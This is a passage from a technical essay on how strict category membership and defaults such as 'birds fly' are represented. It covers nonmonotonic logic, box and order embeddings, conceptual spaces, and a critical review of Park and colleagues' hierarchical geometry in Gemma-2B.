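Any system that passes defaults down one by one also has to treat them as independent. This is reasonable for flight and warm blood, but not for flight and nesting in trees. Given only that most birds nest in trees and that penguins are flightless birds, such a system would conclude that penguins nest in trees. The form of the rules can't show which properties depend on each other, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

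It is also unclear how far people follow this pattern. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments by Elio and Pelletier in which people often resisted applying a default to an individual that was already an exception to another default. This is a little like reasoning by rational closure. Sloman's results for robins and penguins don't answer this question, because his premises were about *all* birds and so were strict.

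### Typical birds and all birds

Description logics are formal languages for defining categories and the relations between them, and people use them to build large medical vocabularies, among other things. Their basic statement is inclusion. "Penguin ⊑ Bird" means that every penguin is a bird. Laura Giordano, Valentina Gliozzi and their colleagues added a typicality operator, T, which selects the most normal members of a category. The penguin example then becomes

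Penguin ⊑ Bird,
T(Bird) ⊑ Flies,
T(Penguin) ⊑ not Flies.

The same symbol, ⊑, expresses both the strict relation and the defaults. "Typical birds fly" is an exceptionless statement about the most normal birds, T(Bird), and it leaves open whether other birds fly. Polly can belong to Bird without belonging to T(Bird). If she is a typical penguin, she must lie outside T(Bird), as all typical penguins do, because they don't fly.

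Giordano and her colleagues interpret T by ranking individuals according to normality, much as Lehmann and Magidor rank worlds. T only separates the most normal members from the rest, so it differs slightly from the typicality that Rosch measured. Two birds can both belong to T(Bird) even if people rate one of them as a better example. The operator also doesn't determine what typical penguins inherit. If the ranking comes from rational closure, they again fail to inherit warm blood.

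One philosophical worry about "the most normal birds" is that there may not be any. Bacchus and colleagues discuss a case from David Poole in which every kind of bird is exceptional in some way. Penguins don't fly, emus are too big, and so on. The most normal birds would have to belong to one of these kinds and, as normal members of it, would share its exceptional trait. But the most normal birds are not supposed to have any exceptional traits, so a single ranking can satisfy all these rules only if there are no birds. Poole showed that every theory has to give up something in such a case, for example the principle that two default conclusions can always be combined into one.

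### Defaults, probabilities and degrees

People outside logic also have theories of rules with exceptions, under which "birds fly" could be a statement about probability or about degrees of truth.

On a probabilistic reading, "birds fly" means that most birds fly, so Polly probably does. If we learn that she is a penguin, we switch to the proportion of penguins that fly, which is zero. Probability can therefore reproduce specificity. Bacchus and colleagues trace the idea to Hans Reichenbach, who recommended using the narrowest category for which we have suitable statistics. They also show that a broader category is sometimes a better guide. Suppose we know that between 70 and 80 per cent of birds chirp, but only that between 0 and 99 per cent of magpies do. For a magpie, the figure for birds seems more useful, since nothing suggests that magpies are different.

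Kraus and colleagues point out that treating a default as a probability above some threshold breaks a principle they accept, that we can reason onwards from a default conclusion without losing confidence in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 91 per cent of birds fly, that 91 per cent of flying birds nest in trees, and that flightless birds never do. With a threshold of 90 per cent, we accept that birds fly and that flying birds nest in trees, so by the principle we should also accept that birds nest in trees. But only about 83 per cent of them do, which is below the threshold.

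Defaults fit better with probabilities that can come as close to 1 as we like. Lehmann and Magidor give each rank a total probability ε times that of the rank before it, and split each rank's total equally among its worlds. We can use this to calculate the probability of each statement from the six worlds in the ranking above.

| Statement | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| A bird flies | 97.1% | 99.7% |
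| A penguin flies | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| A penguin is a bird | 100% | 100% |

As ε shrinks, the probabilities of the default conclusions approach 1, while the probability of the strict conclusion is always 1. These probabilities represent an ordering, not estimates of how many birds fly. Everyday generic statements don't follow statistics closely either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are.

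Bacchus and colleagues read "birds typically fly" as "almost all birds fly" and treat every world compatible with our knowledge as equally likely. Our confidence that Polly flies is then the fraction of those worlds in which she does. They prove that this method gives priority to more specific information and lets exceptional subclasses inherit properties unrelated to the exception.

A fuzzy reading uses degrees of truth. For example, a chicken can flutter over a fence, so it flies to some degree, and we can be completely certain of this. A probability of 0.3 that a bird flies instead measures our uncertainty about whether it flies, and the bird may turn out to fly perfectly well or not at all.

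Degrees of membership are less useful for penguins. Suppose a penguin is a bird only to degree 0.7 and inherits each property of birds to that degree. Then it flies to degree 0.7 and has warm blood to degree 0.7. The first figure is too high and the second too low, and no other choice of degree can correct both. The penguin's failure to fly concerns one property, but lowering its membership in "bird" weakens every property it inherits.

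### Four checks

To test whether a system uses default reasoning, someone can give it the rules "all penguins are birds", "birds fly", "penguins don't fly" and "birds are warm-blooded", and then check four things.

1. **Strict membership kept.** If Polly is a penguin, the system should conclude that she is a bird. It should keep this conclusion whatever else it learns about her, even that she flies.
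2. **Default applied.** If all it knows is that Polly is a bird, it should conclude that she flies. A system that accepts only certain conclusions fails here.
3. **Default overridden by the specific case.** If it then learns that Polly is a penguin, it should conclude that she doesn't fly. Becoming slightly less confident that she flies is not enough.
4. **Unrelated defaults still inherited.** It should conclude that Polly the penguin is warm-blooded. Kirkpatrick and Sterken use a similar pattern, in which a three-legged dog should still be hairy, but their exception is a single animal and not a whole subclass.

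Rational closure passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. Default logic with unprioritised rules fails only the third. A system that treats "birds fly" as "all birds fly" can pass the second check but will contradict itself on the third.

A system could also answer correctly that penguins don't fly and are warm-blooded by looking up stored facts about penguins, without inheriting anything from "bird". To rule this out, a tester can replace the penguin with an invented kind of bird and state only that it doesn't fly.

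## Which shapes in a vector space can express a strict rule, and which a default?

An embedding gives every word or concept a place in a vector space, and most embeddings put related words close together. But closeness represents "is a" poorly because it works in both directions. "Penguin" is as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "penguin", yet not every bird is a penguin.

In the 2010s, researchers designed embeddings in which every concept has a region, and "X is a Y" means that the region for X lies inside the region for Y. They mostly fitted these regions to WordNet and did not look for them inside a language model. Each design still shows what a shape can express, and so what we should expect to find in a model that used that shape.

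### Nested regions are transitive and similarity is not

Nesting makes "is a" transitive, whatever the shape of the regions or the number of dimensions. If the penguin region is inside the bird region, and the bird region is inside the animal region, then every point in the penguin region is also in the animal region.

A cut-off on similarity does not guarantee that "is a" is transitive. Suppose we count X as a Y whenever the angle between their vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the vectors for "car seat", "chair" and "furniture" lie in one plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. A car seat is then a chair and a chair is furniture, but a car seat is not furniture, because their vectors are 80 degrees apart. Half of Hampton's students gave the same answers.

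The order embeddings of Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, are a simple example of nested regions. Every concept gets a vector with no negative coordinates, and X is a Y if each coordinate of X is at least as large as the same coordinate of Y. If "bird" is at (2, 1), its region is everything above and to the right of that point, which includes "penguin" at (3, 4). The most general concept is at the origin. For pairs that don't fit perfectly, there is a penalty,

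E(x, y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)²,

which adds up the squares of the amounts by which X falls short of Y. Training pushes this penalty towards zero for true "is a" pairs and above a fixed margin for false ones.

Vendrov and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 "is a" links withheld from WordNet, mixed with false ones. It classified 90.6 per cent correctly. Chaining the known links, with no learning, scored 88.2 per cent, and a version that used the angle between vectors scored 84.2 per cent. Much of the task therefore depends on transitivity, which the angle version has to learn from examples.

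The regions of order embeddings overlap heavily, which makes it hard to fit in a hierarchy with many branches. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, moved to hyperbolic space, where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with its depth. They place the concepts inside a ball of radius 1 and give each one a cone that opens away from the centre. To make "is a" transitive, they required that if a concept lies in another's cone, its own cone must lie there too. The cones they derived from this have a half-angle ψ given by

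sin ψ = K(1 − r²)/r,

where r is the concept's distance from the centre and K is a constant, so the cones get narrower towards the edge of the ball.

They then had the method predict missing WordNet links. With ten dimensions and half of the links that follow by transitivity in the training data, the cones scored 94.4 per cent on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed links and false alarms. Order embeddings scored 84.1 per cent. With none of those links in the training data, order embeddings did better, scoring 43.0 per cent against 32.2 for the cones.

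*The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) uses light cones from physics as its regions. Each concept has a position in space and a time, and X is a Y if X comes later than Y by at least the distance between them. This relation is transitive because the time gaps along a chain add up, while the direct distance between its ends can't exceed the sum of the distances along the way. Anabalón and colleagues report an exact embedding of 82,115 WordNet nouns in three dimensions, after selecting a single chain of parents for each noun. They checked whether the embedding reproduced the hierarchy used to build it, so the result shows that the geometry can represent that hierarchy, but not that it can predict missing links.

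### Exceptions don't fit inside nested regions

We can add flight to one of these embeddings by treating "things that fly" as another region. If we express "birds fly" by putting the bird region inside the flying region, the penguin region ends up there as well, so nested regions can only express "all birds fly".

Accepting small penalties doesn't let an order embedding treat penguins as an exception to "birds fly". If "penguin" lies in the region for "bird", it is at least as large as "bird" in every coordinate. So wherever we put "flies", "penguin" can't fall further short of it than "bird" does. For example, if we put "flies" at (2, 3), the penalty for "birds fly" is 4, because "bird" at (2, 1) falls short by 2 in the second coordinate. The penalty for "penguins fly" is 0.

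The only way to represent penguins as flightless is to move "penguin" partly outside the bird region. In practice, Vendrov and colleagues and Ganea and colleagues accept imperfect links, because they choose the penalty cut-off that works best on a set of validation pairs. A cut-off above zero makes "is a" only approximately transitive. For example, with concepts at 0, 1 and 2 on a single dimension and a cut-off of 1, the links between neighbouring concepts each have a penalty of 1 and pass, but the link between the two ends has a penalty of 4 and fails. A trained embedding could therefore represent penguins as flightless, but only by making them slightly less than full birds, which confuses membership in a category with inheritance of one of its properties.

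Adding probabilities to the same regions doesn't solve the problem either. Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier proposed in 2017 that the probability of a concept a in an order embedding should be exp(−Σ aᵢ), and that the probability of a and b together should be exp(−Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)). Since no coordinate is negative, the larger of aᵢ and bᵢ is never more than their sum, and so

P(a and b) ≥ P(a) × P(b).

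Dividing by P(b) gives P(a | b) ≥ P(a), so learning one thing can never make another less likely. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that learning that something is a plant couldn't lower the probability that it is a dog. The paper also proves that a broad class of probability measures on such regions has the same defect.

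### Boxes can hold a strict rule and a default together

The regions of an order embedding overlap so much because they all extend to infinity in the same direction. Vilnis and colleagues replaced them with boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit in every dimension and can overlap partly or not at all. The volume of a box is the probability of its concept, and P(Y | X) is the share of X's box that lies inside Y's.

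An invented example needs only one dimension, where boxes are intervals and volume is length. Let "bird" run from 0 to 10, "flies" from 1 to 30 (to leave room for bats and aeroplanes) and "penguin" from 0.2 to 0.7. Then

- P(bird | penguin) = 0.5/0.5 = 1,
- P(flies | bird) = 9/10 = 0.9,
- P(flies | penguin) = 0/0.5 = 0.

"Every penguin is a bird" is a strict rule, while "birds fly" is a default that holds for most birds but fails for penguins. One space can therefore contain both kinds of relation, with penguins still fully counted as birds.

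The strict link also holds when we learn more about Polly the penguin, because whatever remains of the penguin box still lies inside the bird box. If we learn that she flies, nothing remains of the penguin box, and the probability that she is a bird is 0/0, which is undefined. We can avoid this by extending the penguin box slightly, to 1.01. About 1 per cent of penguins then fly, and all of those are birds.

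A box embedding allows penguins to inherit unrelated properties of birds but doesn't require it. Suppose we add a second dimension, in which the bird box also has a height of 10 and "active by day" covers 8 of those 10 units. If the penguin box is as tall as the bird box, 80 per cent of penguins are active by day too. But we could fit the penguin box into the remaining 2 units, and then every penguin would be active only at night. A box embedding can therefore record what penguins are like, but to predict what an unfamiliar kind of bird inherits, it needs a further preference, such as one for tall boxes.

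Vilnis and colleagues showed that boxes can be trained to represent conclusions that new information overturns. In their two-dimensional model of a hand-made set of 19 concepts, the probability of "grizzly bear" rises from 0.12 to 0.29 given "omnivore", then falls to 0.00 given both "omnivore" and "white". Boxes were also at least as accurate as Lai and Hockenmaier's probabilities on a strict hierarchy, scoring 92.2 per cent against 91.6 per cent on the WordNet test that Vendrov and colleagues had used.

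If "flies" has an exact box, "doesn't fly" can't have one, because the space outside a box is not a box. We can still calculate the probability of "doesn't fly" by subtraction. Boxes also have no built-in measure of typicality. The robin and penguin boxes both lie inside the bird box, and containment alone doesn't distinguish the more typical bird. Because volume is a probability, a box embedding treats "birds fly" as a claim about how many birds fly, which doesn't fit many generics well.

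### Conceptual spaces add typicality

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the theory of conceptual spaces to describe human concepts. *Reasoning with Concepts* (Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez, 2023) uses it as a single framework for several kinds of everyday reasoning. The dimensions of a conceptual space stand for qualities such as size, temperature and brightness. Dimensions that always occur together, such as the pitch and loudness of a sound, form a domain. A property like "red" is a region in one domain, while a concept like "apple" covers regions in several, including colour, taste and shape.

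These regions are convex, which means that if two points lie in a region, so does every point on the line between them. A point in the region serves as the concept's prototype, and objects closer to it are more typical. We can also start from the prototypes and assign every object to the nearest one, which divides the space into convex regions.

Nearest-prototype classification separates membership from typicality. Suppose that on a single dimension the bird prototype is at 0 and the fish prototype at 10, with a robin at 0.5 and a penguin at 4. Both animals are closer to 0 than to 10, so both count fully as birds, but the penguin is a less typical bird because it is eight times as far from the bird prototype.

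However, classifying by nearest prototype doesn't guarantee a strict hierarchy. Suppose we classify the same animals more finely, with a penguin prototype at 4 and a trout prototype at 9. A creature at 6 is closer to the penguin prototype than to the trout prototype, but closer to the fish prototype than to the bird prototype, so it is classified as both a penguin and a fish. Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez describe contrasting concepts such as "dog" and "cat" as divisions of the region for their parent category, "mammal". This rules out such cases and makes the hierarchy strict, because the regions are nested, as with boxes.

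### Defaults from distances

Distances matter more for defaults. If someone tells you only that an animal is a bird, you expect it to resemble the prototype, and so to fly, sing and build nests. Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez justify this with a principle of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, by which a speaker who knew that the animal was an ostrich should have told you. Such expectations work as hidden premises, and you drop them when they conflict with what you know.

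Some expectations are stronger than others. If a prototypical member of a category M has property R, Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez measure the strength of the expectation by

T(R) = the distance from the prototype of M to the nearest point in M that lacks R.

An elephant that isn't grey is closer to the elephant prototype than an elephant without a trunk is, so we expect elephants to have trunks more strongly than we expect them to be grey. A strict property is the limiting case, with no exceptions at any distance from the prototype. Having a backbone is strict for birds if no point in the bird region lacks one.

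We can use these distances much as logicians use ranks of normality, by taking the possible birds that fit what we know and considering only those nearest the prototype. Suppose that flight and body temperature are independent dimensions and, to invent some numbers, that the nearest flightless bird is 3 units from the prototype and the nearest cold-blooded one is 5. The nearest bird that is both flightless and cold-blooded is then √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8, units away. If we learn only that a bird is flightless, the nearest fit is a warm-blooded one at distance 3, so we still expect warm blood. Rational closure can't draw this conclusion because it gives warm-blooded and cold-blooded flightless birds the same rank.

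A conceptual space can also represent properties that depend on each other. If birds that don't fly also tend not to nest in trees, the bird region can be shaped so that the flightless bird nearest to the bird prototype nests on the ground. Once we know that the bird is an ostrich, we can measure from the ostrich prototype instead and expect it to be large, run fast and kick hard.

Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez stress that these distances are not probabilities. The prototypical turtle is an adult, although a turtle will very probably die before adulthood. Using distances instead of probabilities helps the theory account for generics that don't follow statistics, but also makes it harder to test. The distances depend on the weight of each dimension, which changes with context. Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez also leave open whether the distance to the nearest exception or some average distance best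 matches how people reason. Someone who can adjust the weights freely could fit almost any set of judgements, so the distances need to come from separate evidence, such as similarity ratings.

### Human ratings of "is a type of"

Comparing a graded geometry with human judgements requires ratings for many word pairs. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) provides them for 2,616 pairs. More than 600 people used a slider to answer questions such as "Is a goose a type of animal?", and the researchers converted the average answers to a scale from 0 to 10.

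The raters scored "cat" 10.0 as a type of animal, "snail" 8.62, "crab" 7.27 and "plant" 0.13. They agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85 between any two raters' rankings. They also distinguished the two directions of the relation, which a measure of similarity can't do. They scored spinach as a type of vegetable 10.0, and vegetable as a type of spinach 0.55.

We can't tell from the crab's score whether people thought crabs were poor examples of animals or doubted that they are animals at all. To keep the task simple, Vulić and colleagues didn't separate typicality from graded membership. If a model's geometry matches HyperLex, it matches a mixture of the two.

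The ratings also give little support to the idea that people judge distant links by chaining similarities, because ratings should then fall as the chain gets longer. For nouns, the average rose from 7.99 for pairs one WordNet step apart to 8.62 for pairs at least four steps apart. Vulić and colleagues suggest that very general categories such as "animal" are easier to judge, but they add that their sample may contain more typical examples at longer distances.

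### How a vector can override a default

A language model's final step uses inner products, so we also need to ask what projections can express. A cut-off on a projection selects the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the directions for "bird" and "animal" differ, neither region lies wholly inside the other, because some vectors extend far along the bird direction and backwards along the animal direction, and others do the reverse. A strict rule between two properties calculated this way can therefore hold only for the vectors that the model actually produces, not throughout the space.

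Schockaert (2021) gives a similar example in *Modelling Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Attribute Dependencies with Embeddings*. Suppose a readout of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the probability of "mother" should equal the probability of "parent" times that of "female". At the zero vector all three probabilities are 0.5, but the rule requires the probability of "mother" to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He therefore asks only whether rules hold for vectors built from known attributes.

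Within that limit, addition can override a default. Suppose the vector for "penguin" is the vector for "bird" plus an offset for what is special about penguins. Because readouts are inner products, the readout for "penguin" is the readout for "bird" plus the readout for the offset.

| Readout | Bird vector | Penguin offset | Penguin vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a bird | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flies | +2 | −5 | −3 |
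| Is warm-blooded | +3 | 0 | +3 |

The penguin is as much a bird as the parent category is, and it inherits warm blood but doesn't fly. The usual logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), converts the flight readouts to probabilities of about 88 per cent for a bird and 5 per cent for a penguin.

If we instead represent the penguin as a weaker bird, say 0.4 times the bird vector, its readouts are 0.4, +0.8 and +1.2. Shrinking the vector can represent low typicality, but flight remains positive, so it has the same drawback as a lower degree of membership.

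Offsets make membership strict only if every kind of bird has an offset with a bird readout of zero. Park and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for language models. Finding a zero readout for penguins doesn't show that the condition holds for all birds, since another bird's offset could have a bird readout of −0.6.

Adding vectors also can't handle every combination of rules. Suppose that we average the vectors for an animal and its surroundings, and want a linear readout for "can breathe". Fish can breathe in water and robins can breathe in air, but not the other way round. Write s for each word's readout and c for the cut-off. We need

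s(fish) + s(water) ≥ 2c and s(robin) + s(air) ≥ 2c,
s(fish) + s(air) < 2c and s(robin) + s(water) < 2c.

The first line implies that the four readouts add up to at least 4c, and the second that they add up to less than 4c, so no choice of vectors works. Schockaert uses this argument to show that averaging with a linear readout can't represent every set of strict rules, and he reaches the same conclusion for defaults. If we replace negative coordinates with zero before the readout, an operation called ReLU, suitable vectors exist for both strict rules and defaults. Combining attributes in the style of an order embedding, by taking the largest value in each coordinate, can represent strict rules but not defaults.

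These limits apply to vectors built by simple averaging. Language models have non-linear steps in every layer, so a model could compute that a fish is out of water before the final linear step. Schockaert's results concern what an embedding could represent, and don't show what training would produce.

### What each encoding predicts

Researchers can test these possibilities by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's state and observing how its output changes. In the table of invented numbers above, adding the bird vector k times to the penguin vector changes the flight readout to −3 + 2k, which becomes positive, meaning that the penguin flies, once k exceeds 1.5. Adding a vector that affects only the "is a bird" readout would leave the flight readout at −3. A model could also have a non-linear step that switches flight off whenever the context mentions a penguin, and then neither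 vector would have much effect on flight. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether the "bird" vector also contains the usual properties of birds.

Membership and properties can have different encodings. In both the box and offset examples, membership is strict and flight is a default. A strict encoding requires only that all birds' projections pass the cut-off. The projections don't have to be equal, but equal projections are the simplest form, and the table gives the predictions for that form.

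| Encoding | Projection of "penguin" onto the bird direction | Steering towards "bird" | Property readouts for penguins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | As far as "robin", apart from noise | Raises "robin" and "penguin" by the same factor | Every property encoded as strict for birds; this would wrongly include flight if "birds fly" were strict |
| Typicality-weighted | Less far than "robin", in line with human typicality ratings | Raises "robin" more than "penguin" | All bird properties are weaker, and none is reversed |
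| Default | No drop just because penguins can't fly | Makes flight more likely for an unspecified bird; for a penguin, flight stays blocked unless the push outweighs the override | Flight is absent, but unrelated properties such as warm blood remain |

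## Does the best-known geometry of hierarchy make every member equal?

In the ideal case, the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed for language models does make every member equal. Every word in a category projects equally far onto the category's vector, so "penguin" is exactly as much a bird as "robin". Real models only approximate this, and what we can learn from the approximation about strict and graded categories depends on where the equality comes from.

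### What a vector for "animal" has to do

Park and colleagues call one category subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's. They extend this definition to contrasts between two categories. For example, "parrot rather than eagle" is subordinate to "bird" because parrots and eagles are both birds, but "dog rather than eagle" is not.

Moving along the vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing features that can vary independently. For hierarchies, Park and colleagues also require that it not change subordinate concepts, such as whether the animal is a mammal or a bird. Otherwise, the vector could make animals more likely mainly by making mammals more likely, and it would then represent a mixture of the two categories.

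The theory also needs a space in which right angles mean something. If you draw two perpendicular lines on a rubber sheet and stretch the sheet, the lines will usually stop being perpendicular. Park and colleagues therefore fix the stretching by replacing each unembedding vector γ(y) with

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. After this step, called whitening, the vocabulary spreads out equally in every direction. They transform the model's states in the opposite way, so that the probabilities of all words stay the same. The aim is a space in which concepts that vary independently, such as language and sex, lie at right angles.

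### Why every member has to project equally

The proof takes a few lines. In a state ℓ, the logarithm of the odds of "dog" against "cat" is ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat)). If we add the animal vector a, these log odds change by

a · (g(dog) − g(cat)).

"Dog rather than cat" is a contrast subordinate to "animal", so the push must not change it, and this quantity must be zero. "Dog" and "cat" therefore have the same inner product with a. The same is true of any two animal words, and of any two words that aren't about animals. The push must make animal words more likely relative to non-animal words, so the animal words' shared value is higher than the non-animal words'.

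Park and colleagues then choose the origin so that non-members project to 0. They choose the vector's length so that members project to 1 when we divide the inner product by the square of that length.

Suppose instead that "robin" projects onto the bird vector at 1.2 and "penguin" at 0.8. A push along the bird vector large enough to raise an average bird's logit (its score before the exponential) by 1 would raise the logit of "robin" by 1.2 and "penguin" by 0.8. The odds of "robin" against "penguin" would then grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.49, and a push three times as large would make them grow by a factor of about 3.3. The definition rules this out, because a pure bird vector must not favour one bird over another.

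The theorem applies to vectors that meet the definition, and researchers have to measure whether a model contains any. Under the theorem, a model could still use a second direction, perpendicular to "bird", to represent how typical each bird is, while giving every bird the same projection onto "bird" itself. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate equality, with members' projections scattered around the ideal value by amounts that are small compared with the gap between members and non-members.

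A default such as "birds fly" does not clearly fit this scheme. Some birds fly and some don't, and the same is true of other animals, so "flies" is not subordinate to "bird" and seems to count as a concept that can vary independently. Adding the "bird" vector should then leave unchanged the probability that the next word names something that flies. But if most bird words name birds that fly, making the next word more likely to name a bird will normally raise that probability too. A vector that fully met the definition would represent only membership in the category, without the usual properties of birds.

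### Why a child category adds a step at right angles

The second main theorem, hierarchical orthogonality, extends the equality from words to whole subcategories. The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" represents the contrast between birds and other animals. This contrast is subordinate to "animal", so a push along "animal" must not affect it. In the whitened space, this means that the difference is perpendicular to the animal vector:

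ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

For example, let "animal" be (3, 0, 0), "bird" (3, 4, 0) and "mammal" (3, 0, 4). Both child vectors contain the whole animal vector and add a step at right angles to it. The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is (0, 4, −4), which is also perpendicular to "animal", so making the output more animal-like favours neither. The two children also resemble each other, with a cosine of 0.36, because they share the animal part. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

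The equation holds only if the child vector projects onto the parent at exactly 1, as a member word does. If "bird" projected onto "animal" at 0.8, the left-hand side would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 times the squared length of the animal vector. The difference vector for a subcategory that was a little less than fully animal would therefore point slightly backwards along "animal".

In the terms of the previous section's penguin table, every child's offset has a parent readout of zero. This is the simplest geometric form of strict subsumption, and it applies at every level of the hierarchy.

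### How they estimated the vectors

To find the vector for each WordNet category, Park and colleagues used an estimator that looks for a direction along which the category's members have a high average projection and vary little around it. If μ is the average of the members' whitened vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, it looks for the direction u with the largest value of

(u · μ)² / (uᵀ Σ u).

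The numerator is the squared average projection and the denominator is the variance of the projections. This is a sensible way to find the vector the theory describes, but it means the method searches for a direction in which the members are equal.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, "robin" is at (1.2, 0.2) and "penguin" is at (0.8, 0.6). Their projections onto the first axis are 1.2 and 0.8, and their projections onto the direction of their average also differ. But both have an inner product of 1.4 with the diagonal direction (1, 1). A method that minimises variance will select the diagonal, which makes robins and penguins look equal, even if the first axis is the one that matters to people.

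Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, which leaves far more freedom. If a category has no more words than there are dimensions, and no word's vector is a linear combination of the others, some direction gives all of its words the same projection, whatever they mean. Park and colleagues use a statistical correction that keeps the estimator from fitting the words this closely. Even so, equal projections among the words used to fit a vector are weak evidence.

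### What they measured

They therefore fitted each vector to 70 per cent of a category's words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. The held-out words projected close to 1 on average, and random words projected close to 0. As a control, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the unembedding vectors so that each word received another word's vector. The held-out words then projected close to 0. Gemma's vectors must therefore contain something that animal words share, including animal words not used in the fitting.

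But an average close to 1 doesn't show that each member projects at 1, since a robin at 1.2 and a penguin at 0.8 also average 1. Park and colleagues report the standard deviation for each category, but they don't examine which words project further than others or compare the projections with human typicality ratings.

They also calculated the effect of adding a unit-length vector for a parent contrast, such as "animal rather than plant", to the model's state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds over all pairs of words from the two categories.

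| Push | Effect on the parent contrast | Child contrast | Effect on the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | From mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| From fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | From crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | From athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, a push towards animals makes words for animals much more likely relative to words for plants, and hardly changes the odds of words for mammals relative to words for reptiles. This fits the theory. The change in log odds is the inner product of the push with the difference between two word vectors. It is the same in every context, so it can be calculated without generating text.

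The standard deviations matter more for typicality. For a mammal-reptile pair one standard deviation above the average, the push changes the log odds by about 1.16, which multiplies the odds by more than three. The average is near zero because many pairs move in opposite directions. After whitening, the difference between two words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, along any direction of length 1. The standard deviations for the child contrasts are 1.22, 1.54 and 1.14, so animals differ along the animal direction nearly as much as arbitrary words differ along an arbitrary direction.

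If the gap between plants and animals counts as 1, the standard deviation for pairs of mammals and reptiles is 1.22/5.13, or about 0.24. A difference of 0.4, like the one between the invented robin and penguin, would be less than two standard deviations. The table is therefore equally compatible with a typicality gradient of that size and with scatter unrelated to typicality. We can't tell which it is from WordNet, because its categories are yes-or-no.

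### The same picture from nonsense categories

Critics of the paper reran its code on other word lists. One sorted emotion words into categories such as joy and sadness, and another had five invented categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects. The plots for both showed the same right angles as the plots for animals. The animal categories still produced the right angles when the critics replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

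Suppose that "teapot", "Tuesday" and "gravel" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that we declare them a category, with "teapot" as a subcategory of its own. The natural vector for the parent is the average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the child's is (1, 0, 0). The parent's squared length is 1/3, and so is its inner product with the child. The child therefore projects onto the parent with a coefficient of exactly 1, and the difference between them is perpendicular to the parent. All three words are also equal members of the category. The same result holds whenever the word vectors are perpendicular and the child's words are among the parent's.

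Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random vectors in a space of that size are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so it is typically within a few hundredths of zero.

The critics made a similar point about polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of polygons. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives such as {mammal, bird, fish} by the polytope whose corners are the alternatives' vectors. They prove that this polytope takes the simplest possible form, which is a triangle for three alternatives, if the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities. But any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, almost any small set of vectors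 will form a shape of this kind, whether or not the categories make sense.

The complaint about emotions is less persuasive. The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. The two were nearly perpendicular instead, and the critics took this as a sign that whitening hides real structure. But Park and colleagues' theory doesn't require two children of the same parent, such as joy and sadness under emotion, to be opposites.

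### Which results survive

Park and colleagues had found part of the problem. When they used all the words in each category, the differences between child and parent vectors were perpendicular to the parent vectors even after shuffling. They attributed this to set inclusion. To remove it, they drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, so that some of the child's words were no longer among the parent's.

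If meaningless vectors are nearly perpendicular, a word projects onto the parent at about 1 when the parent's sample includes it and at about 0 otherwise. On average, the parent's sample includes 70 per cent of the child's words, so the child vector projects at about 0.7 and misses perpendicularity by 0.3 of the parent's squared length. The cosine should then be about −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as the child, and about −0.19 for one with three times as many. Park and colleagues mention a cosine of −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, which is about nine times the standard deviation for two random directions. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed close to 0.

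This is largely the held-out test in another form. If a parent vector is fitted without some of the child's words, the child vector can project onto it at 1 only if those missing words also project at about 1. Nonsense categories should fail both tests, because shuffling the vectors turns every WordNet category into a random collection.

| Result | Do meaningless categories show it too? |
|---|---|
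| Right angles in the plots of animal words | Yes |
| Triangles and other polytopes | Yes |
| Right angles when the estimator uses all the words | Yes |
| A push along the parent leaves the child contrast unchanged on average | Probably, because the vectors were fitted to all the words, including those in the table |
| Held-out members project close to 1 | No |
| Right angles with separate samples for parent and child | No |
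| Similar vectors for categories with the same parent, such as birds and mammals | No: after shuffling they are nearly perpendicular |

The last three results are good evidence that Gemma's final layer reflects WordNet's categories and some of their arrangement. The critics therefore go too far in claiming that the paper's findings follow trivially from whitening and high dimensions, though they are right about the most striking pictures.

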